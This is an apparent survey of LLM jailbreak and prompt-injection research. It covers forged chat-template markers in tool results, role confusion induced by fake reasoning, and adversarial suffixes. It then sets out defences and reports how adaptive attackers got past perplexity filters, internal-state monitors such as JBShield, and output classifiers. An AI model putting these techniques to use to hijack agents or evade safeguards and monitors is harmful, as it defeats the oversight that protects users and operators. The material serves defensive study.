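In an earlier experiment on Qwen3-8B, described in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the markers into single characters. This lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result when they used this measure on Qwen3-8B, but on Llama 3.1 the probability fell by 40 points. When they let Qwen3-8B write full replies, the same split lowered the attack's success rate by 54 points. On Qwen3-8B, the earlier measure was so close to its maximum that it could hardly register a difference.

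### What the special token contributes

Zhan and colleagues also replaced only the embeddings, or input vectors, at the forged markers, leaving the token sequence unchanged. The table shows the harmful-action attack's success rates in percent.

| Embedding at the marker | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| Average of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker | 76.9 | 58.4 |
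| Nearest ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| A different special token | 86.9 | 96.1 |

On Llama 3.1, the attack worked just as well when the marker was replaced with an ordinary token that has a similar embedding. The attack therefore depends on the embedding and doesn't require the marker itself.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat these embeddings as signs of a new turn because, in chat training, the markers appear only at real turn boundaries. To support this, they compared three chat models with their base models. All three chat models favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers were special tokens, but none of the base models did. The last row of the table is harder to explain, because the replacement tokens normally mark the end of a text or a tool call. The models may have learned a broader association between special tokens and control of the conversation.

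The gap was smaller in complete agent tasks, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B on 409 AgentDojo cases. Fewer attacks succeed on this benchmark in the first place, which limits how much the tokens can affect the success rate.

### Forged turns in a user's message

Yang and colleagues tested forged markers in user messages. They gave five models a simple task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, and put the text in the user's turn. The text ended with an injected instruction to print a particular code. Before this instruction, the forged version closed the user's turn, added a short assistant reply and opened a new user turn.

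On average, the instruction worked 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with markers as ordinary text, and 99.9% with markers as special tokens. The appearance of the markers added 30.4 points, and the special tokens added only 7.1 more. There was little room for an increase above 92.8%, so the small gain from special tokens may not contradict the results for tool outputs, though it seems to.

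The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The success rates now varied much more between models.

| Model | No markers | Ordinary tokens | Special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
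| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

On Llama and Ministral, special tokens helped the forged turn get past a rule that stopped almost every plain injection. They made little difference on Qwen3.8, and gpt-oss-20b followed the instruction in nearly every case with or without them. Printing a code is harmless, so these figures don't show how often forged markers would get a model to answer a dangerous request.

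### What the usual setting misses

The split_special_tokens setting should prevent forged special tokens, but it affects only tokens that the tokenizer's configuration lists as special. In many models, the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning are added to the vocabulary as ordinary tokens. The setting doesn't split these markers, so an attacker can still forge them.

Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, an attacker could still forge markers for tools or reasoning with the setting on. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in 56.6% of 256 tokenizers. The rate was 84.7% for Qwen's tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The two samples probably overlap heavily, since both start from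 Hugging Face's most popular models.

The markers that remain exposed are weaker than a forged system turn. When Zhan and colleagues built an attack from these markers alone, it scored 9 to 20 points higher with special tokens than with ordinary ones. But agents receive untrusted text mainly through tool results, so the setting doesn't protect the place where an attacker is most likely to use these markers.

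Both groups propose tokenizing untrusted text separately, with a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce special tokens. The template's own markers are still encoded as special tokens, and everything in a message becomes ordinary tokens. This meets the condition E(t) ∩ C = ∅ and requires no retraining. Zhan and colleagues ran 545 harmless AgentDojo tool results through their version, and none of the tokens changed.

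Deleting markers from the text is a cruder solution because it damages messages that legitimately discuss them, such as a programmer's question about a template. When Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or edit markers in a text, accuracy was 59.9% with separate tokenization and 2.2% with deletion. Deletion can also miss markers with altered spellings. Chang and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in their forged templates at random, and the attacks still outperformed plain injections on all three models they tested.

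A model can still recognise a forgery written in ordinary tokens despite separate tokenization, which can make some forgeries more effective. In Yang and colleagues' tests without the protective sentence, a forged system turn worked 46.9% of the time with special tokens and 68.0% with ordinary ones. With ordinary tokens, the injected instruction stays inside the user's real turn, where the model may be more likely to follow it.

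Attackers can also adapt. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 replacement spellings for each model's markers, chose the best one on a separate set of cases, and tested it against their defence. The table shows success rates in percent for the harmful-action attack.

| Model | Best attack without the defence | Best of six simple respellings | Best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
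| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

On every model except Qwen3-8B, the search replaced each marker with a single ordinary token that had a similar embedding. The defence guarantees that a message contains no special tokens, but an attacker who knows the model can get most of the same effect with ordinary ones.

### Role confusion

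*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models identify the speaker more by the style of the text than by its role markers. A model can then mistake a command on a web page for the user's because it sounds like something a user would write.

To test this, they built role probes. They took neutral web text, placed the same passages between the markers of five different roles, and trained a probe to predict the role from the state at each token. Since the text was identical in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. If h is the state at a token, then

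user score = P(user | h)

The other roles have scores of the same kind. The researchers then applied the probes to a real conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The model's reasoning got an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation placed between user markers.

A repeat of the test on four models used messages from real users. Even between tool markers, these messages had average user scores of 76% to 88%, and the tool score never exceeded 20%.

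Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that needs no forged markers. They took a harmful request and added invented reasoning, in the target model's style, that ended by concluding the model should comply. The attack succeeded on about 60% of requests across six OpenAI models that almost always refused the same requests without it. It worked about as well when the reasoning was absurd, such as that the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

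Attacks with higher reasoning scores succeeded more often, from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. A similar test used commands hidden in web pages, with introductions such as "The following text is from the user". Success rose from 2% to 70% as the user score increased.

These results are strong evidence that style affects whether an attack works, but weaker evidence that the model misidentifies the speaker. The probe was trained on neutral text, so a high score on text that sounds like reasoning may partly reflect the text's style or subject. Rewriting the reasoning may also have made the argument less persuasive for reasons other than how closely it resembled the model's own thoughts. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues say the newest closed models mostly resist this attack.

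In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They used AUROC to measure how well several internal signals separate injected prompts from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen injected prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Signal | Qwen3.6: successful | Qwen3.6: failed | Gemma 4: successful | Gemma 4: failed |
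|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The role probe distinguished successful injections from failed ones, as the role-confusion account predicts, though only slightly on Gemma 4. Attention was more closely related to success on both models. The adapted probe measured how much the injected text resembled a system message, whereas Ye and colleagues measured how much it resembled a user's message or reasoning. The test therefore supports the general idea but does not repeat the original experiment.

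### Where the two accounts conflict

Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B don't identify the speaker by style alone. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attack lost most of its effect on these models when the markers became ordinary tokens, even though the words and style stayed the same. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model is therefore too strong for these models.

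Those results are compatible with the weaker claim that style can outweigh a marker. A model could use both as evidence of who is speaking, and a forged turn may be powerful because it puts a real marker directly before text that also sounds like an instruction. How much each counts seems to depend on the model. Only the Qwen3 family appears in both main studies, and their findings on it largely agree, because Qwen3-8B relied mainly on the text when reasoning was on.

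Ye and colleagues measured internal states between genuine markers, while Zhan and colleagues counted tool calls after forged ones. Running the role probes on Zhan and colleagues' identical texts would test the two accounts more directly. If special tokens raise the forged turn's system score and this makes the attack succeed more often, markers and style both work by changing which role the model assigns to the speaker. If the success rate changes but the score does not, the markers must also work in some other way.

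### Forged markers and optimised suffixes

A forged marker and an adversarial suffix can both appear just before the closing template tokens. A forged marker makes the user's turn seem to end early, so the attacker can write what looks like a system message or a new request. A suffix stays within a normal user turn and changes how the model responds to it.

Forging a marker takes little work if the attacker knows the template, and the same forged turn can carry many instructions. The forgery works only if the tokenizer turns the marker into a special token or the model recognises its text as a marker. GCG needs a long search using some model's weights, but its suffixes consist of ordinary tokens, so tokenizing messages separately doesn't stop them.

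Forged markers and adversarial suffixes may have similar effects inside the model. Chang and colleagues found that, in two models, forged markers shifted the last prompt token's attention from the user's instruction to the attacker's, much as GCG suffixes draw attention away from a harmful request. Attackers can also combine the two methods. Other special-token attacks add markers to existing jailbreaks or search automatically for more effective forged templates. Zhan and colleagues' search for replacement markers resembles a suffix search, since its most successful results often contained no recognisable markers.

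## Defences and the point at which each acts

A GCG suffix consists of ordinary tokens in a part of the prompt where the user may write, so a service can't simply forbid it. Developers can instead screen or rewrite the text before the model reads it, add instructions around it in the template, train the model to resist such attacks, monitor the model's internal states, or check the reply.

How well a defence seems to work depends heavily on whether the attacker in the test knew about it. Papers often test a new defence with attacks designed for undefended models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

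The attackers included search programs, a language model trained to write attacks, and more than 500 people in an online competition. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient-based searches like GCG less reliable than these methods. A defence that stops GCG may therefore fail against stronger attacks.

### Perplexity filters

Most GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a service can reject messages that contain very improbable text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of n tokens is under a language model:

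perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens))

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Keep it short." probabilities of 0.05, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.002, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.002, or about 4.7. This is as if the model were picking each token from roughly five equally likely ones. Four gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, have a perplexity of 10,000.

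A long request can keep a short suffix from being detected, because the ordinary text lowers the perplexity of the whole message. If the six tokens of the limerick request have a perplexity of 10, the request and the gibberish suffix together have a perplexity of only about 158. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over short windows and reject the message if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

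Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both the whole-message and windowed perplexity filters on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. At most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes passed the whole-message filter, and none passed the windowed one. But the whole-message filter also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected 9%. When the search for suffixes also tried to keep perplexity low, the suffixes soon stopped working, so the filter looked hard to beat with the methods of 2023.

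Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, came to a different conclusion using stronger attacks. Their filter needs no neural network. It estimates the probability of each token from how often that token followed the previous one in a trillion tokens of text:

P(b after a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

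The filter then computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that lets through 99.9% of normal text. It stopped almost all ordinary GCG suffixes. The researchers next adapted five attacks to the filter and ran them on ten models, all with Llama 2's original safety prompt. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
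| GCG | 28 | 24 |
| PRS, a random search for a suffix | 89 | 82 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 19 |
| BEAST, which builds a fluent suffix | 10 | 10 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 |

Fluent suffixes are the obvious way to get past a perplexity filter, and the filter did not change BEAST's average success rate. But BEAST was weak even without the filter, and GCG, which the researchers had adapted to the filter, still did better. PRS puts fixed text around the request as well as adding a suffix, so its high success rate doesn't measure the effect of the suffix alone.

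Newer attacks that use fluent text can be harder to defend against. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter had almost no effect on its attack prompts, and that SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in the message, was also largely ineffective.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary requests. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, the lenient filter reduced PRS's success rate from 90% to 62%. With a threshold that rejects 5% of normal text, it was difficult to get PRS's success rate above 25%. Even the lenient filter, which Boreiko and colleagues built from mostly English text, rejected 29% of requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

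A filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities instead of word counts gave the same 62%, but the attacker needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues warn that such a filter can look safer than it is, because a test with limited computation may end before the attack succeeds.

### Rewriting or shortening the message

A service can have another language model paraphrase a suspicious message instead of rejecting it. A paraphrase of "Write a limerick about cats" plus a string of gibberish will probably keep the request and drop the gibberish. A milder method, retokenisation, keeps the text but randomly splits it into smaller tokens, so "garden" might reach the model as "gar" and "den".

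Jain and colleagues tried both on suffixes optimised for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 5 | 52 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 96 | 33 | 52 | 31 |
| Alpaca 7B | 96 | 88 | – | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It barely helped Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the models' scores on ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%, partly because the paraphrasing model sometimes answered a request instead of rewording it.

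Retokenisation was a weaker defence and slightly raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered. The models may have learned to refuse mainly when harmful requests are split into their usual tokens. Retokenisation also lowered Vicuna's win rate in a test of ordinary answers from 54% to 48%.

Attackers who knew about these defences had mixed results against them. With full access to the paraphrasing model, Jain and colleagues got an adversarial string through it intact. When they adapted their attack to retokenisation, it did no better than the original suffixes, but they made only one fairly simple attempt.

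*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested paraphrasing on newer models. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the rise on Mistral is from 10 successes to 12. The attacks used role-play and disguised text, not optimised suffixes, and were not adapted to the defence. The automatic judge also counted some refusals, particularly from Llama 3.1, as successes because they contained curly apostrophes.

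A service can also find a request hidden by a suffix using erase-and-check, which deletes tokens from the message and checks the shortened versions for harmful content. Deleting the last four tokens of the ten-token example leaves "Write a limerick about cats." If the checker recognises that request, no suffix of up to four tokens can hide it. Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes this protection as certified, meaning that it holds against any attacker within the stated limit.

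The number of checks grows with the maximum suffix length covered. Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens requires checking 21 versions of every message. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one version of about 19% of harmless messages. The versions of one message resemble each other, so the real figure should be lower. But shortening can make a harmless message look dangerous, as when "How do I kill the aphids on my roses?" loses its last words.

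*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) applies a similar idea to text from web pages and tools, using a language model to delete planted instructions before the main model reads the text. Handwritten attacks aimed at this filter succeeded less than 1% of the time, though a stronger automated attack with knowledge of the system succeeded in some cases. The same filter would be little use against a suffix in a user's message, because it can treat any command in a web page as suspicious, but a user's message is supposed to contain commands.

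### Safety instructions in the template

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, however the user presents them. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, this lowered the attack success rate by 40 percentage points on both models, to 10% on Mistral 7B and 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. The test has the same weaknesses as their paraphrasing test. They also didn't measure how many harmless requests the models refused, the problem that had led Meta to withdraw Llama 2's safety prompt.

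Attackers who know about the safety prompt can search for attacks with it in place, as the experiment with the word "purple" showed on a small scale. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO, a method that optimises the wording of the safety prompt against known attacks. Against RPO, their trained attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests and their gradient search on 96%.

A service can also place a reminder after the user's text. The garden centre might insert "Only discuss gardening." between position 22 and the closing template tokens, so that the suffix no longer comes directly before them. But the reminder's states can take in information from the suffix, and the closing tokens can still attend to the suffix directly.

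Prompt Sandwiching, a defence against prompt injection, uses this placement by repeating the user's task after the text from a tool. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and adds an instruction to focus on it. In agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. These results are indirect evidence about suffixes, because the attacker's text came from a tool and the reminder repeated a task rather than a safety rule.

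### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. If θ stands for the model's weights and s for a suffix, the ideal version looks for the θ that minimises

average over harmful requests of [max over s of −log Pθ(refusal | request + s)]

The maximum pairs each request with the suffix that does the most damage to the current model. As the weights change, old suffixes may stop working and the search has to start again. A single GCG run in 2023 tested 256,000 candidates, so repeating it for every training example would take an enormous amount of compute.

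Jain and colleagues instead trained models on attacks written by people. This hardly affected GCG, which still succeeded on 95 to 96% of requests to models based on the first Llama. When they also trained the model to make harmful answers less likely, it repeated the same word in reply to almost everything.

Latent adversarial training makes the search take less computation by changing the model's internal states directly instead of looking for tokens. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the attack still takes about two-thirds of the computation when it runs for eight steps. They reduced the total by an average of 29.6%, partly by computing attacks on a trimmed copy of the model, but with a moderate loss of robustness. They worked with models that classify text, so their figures don't show how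 often a chatbot would refuse.

One of their results also matters for chatbots. Correcting only the state of the last token, in the last layer, did little to stop suffix attacks. A simplified form of their theorem explains why a correction at one token can fail:

change in the last token's attention output ≥ ‖sum of αₜWΔₜ over the earlier suffix tokens‖ − E

Here αₜ is the attention weight on suffix token t, Δₜ is the disturbance that remains in that token's state, and W turns a state into a value vector. E covers imperfect correction and changes in the attention weights. If E is small, the next layer brings the disturbance back from the earlier tokens. Correcting a longer stretch at the end of the text, before the late layers, worked much better. By the same reasoning, repairing only the state at position 27 of a chat prompt would still let the suffix act through positions 19 to 26.

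Training has worked well against some other attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse when a prompt was filled with examples of an assistant giving harmful or insulting replies. About 4,000 training examples nearly eliminated this jailbreak, even at its maximum length, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before training. In some tests the attacker knew that the service removed role markers, so it used substitutes, but nobody searched for new attacks on the trained model.

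Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert internal states that lead to harmful output, did much worse under that kind of test. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Drawing on earlier work on image classifiers, they argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't prepare a model for new ones. Deeper safety training may depend less on the particular attack, because it teaches the model to refuse even after its reply has begun harmfully, whatever caused it to begin that way.

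### Marking who is speaking

Training a model on the instruction hierarchy should help the gardening bot, since the garden centre's rule outranks the customer's request for a limerick. But a gibberish suffix weakens the refusal that the hierarchy should produce, without adding a competing instruction for the model to rank. When someone asks for help with a weapon and there is no system prompt, there may be no conflict between roles.

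StruQ and Meta SecAlign train models to separate a trusted task from untrusted data. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with a search adapted to the defence. Their trained attacker beat StruQ in every case they tried. In both tests the attacker's text was in the data, where the model should have ignored any instruction. An attacker who puts a suffix in the user's turn has an advantage, because the model is supposed to act on what the user writes.

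Some designs build the role into every token instead of relying on markers at the start and end of a turn. A simple version adds a learned vector u for the role to the usual embedding e:

input at position i = e(tokenᵢ) + u(roleᵢ)

The service assigns the role from its list of messages, so if a user types a forged system turn, every token in it still carries the user vector. *The Illusion of Role Separation* changes the position IDs at the boundary between roles for a similar purpose. Either design could make forged markers less effective, although a model might still respond to the style of the text.

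Neither design directly addresses an adversarial suffix. The tokens at positions 19 to 22 would carry the user vector, which correctly marks them as the user's text, but the model could still comply.

### Monitors inside the model

Latent Guard, hijacking suppression and detaching all act on the model's internal states, where even a fluent suffix may leave traces. JBShield, another defence of this type, reads the state at the last token for signs of harmful content and signs of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm if it finds both. Its developers reported that GCG attacks adapted to it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

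Derya and Sunar re-examined that result with a new informed attack and reached a success rate of 53.4%. This rate counts only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search found a suffix to test. The attack worked on 47 of those, or 47% of all requests. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the reported rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. A version of JBShield that also corrects the model's states lowered the rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

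Their replacement, called Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how closely the states at the last five tokens align with the refusal direction in three layers. In Llama 3's usual template, the last five tokens are the closing template tokens. The 15 measurements form a vector f, which the monitor compares with typical vectors for harmless requests and for plain harmful ones:

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

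μ is the average vector for one kind of request, and Σ describes how the measurements normally vary together. The monitor raises an alarm if f is far from both averages. A plain harmful request shouldn't trigger it, because the model's own refusal should handle that case.

An attacker with full knowledge of this monitor succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. That is a much better result, but it comes from one model and from attacks that the monitor's developers designed. JBShield's original 0% also came from its developers' tests.

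The 7% also depends on a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary requests, which would be a lot for a public chatbot. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor caught 81% of the suffixes made to beat JBShield, down from 100%. Even at the 5% rate, it missed 12% of ordinary GCG prompts and 42% of the fluent prompts written by PAIR.

### Classifiers that read the reply

A classifier that checks the model's reply can block a dangerous answer even after a suffix has overcome the model's refusal. The suffix may be hard to recognise, but a dangerous answer has to contain dangerous information in some form. To get past the classifier, the attacker needs a reply that is useful without being flagged as harmful.

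Anthropic's first classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked prompts and replies separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some replies looked harmless unless considered alongside the user's request, so they built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the conversation while the model is still writing.

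The latest version adds a cheap probe that reads the protected model's internal states during every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

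| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Testers found eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate.

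These testers were trying to defeat the safeguards and could learn from earlier failures, so the test was much harder than one with a fixed list of attacks. No one found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the paid programme found such jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that had worked on the first system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

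The final system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% in the original paper, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, but their own table shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Scientists may be refused more often than average, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The system adds about 1% to computation, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

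The classifiers in these tests covered only a narrow range of dangerous subjects. Broader safeguards can block more legitimate work. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak involving computer security. Anthropic brought the model back in July 2026 with new safeguards, which also covered some clearly harmless uses, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

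When developers know exactly what must not appear in a reply, ordinary program code can check for it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping a model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't carry over to classifiers for harmful content, because a model can phrase dangerous advice in many ways, which makes it much harder to recognise than a password.

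### Deployed systems and repeated attempts

Commercial chatbots usually combine several defences, and their overall strength varies widely. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques against each of four systems (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

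| System | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The test can't show which defence made the difference. It also used known techniques instead of attacks designed for each system, so the two zeros are weaker evidence than a failed attempt by an informed attacker would be.

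UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has developed an automated attack that learns from a classifier's responses. It produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and succeeded against the classifier that screens prompts for GPT-5. The attack is hard to stop in a single conversation, but the search is flagged many times before it succeeds. The institute therefore recommends monitoring batches of messages as well as individual ones. Batch monitoring could also expose someone who tests many candidate suffixes on a live service, but not someone who finds a working suffix on an open model and sends it only once.
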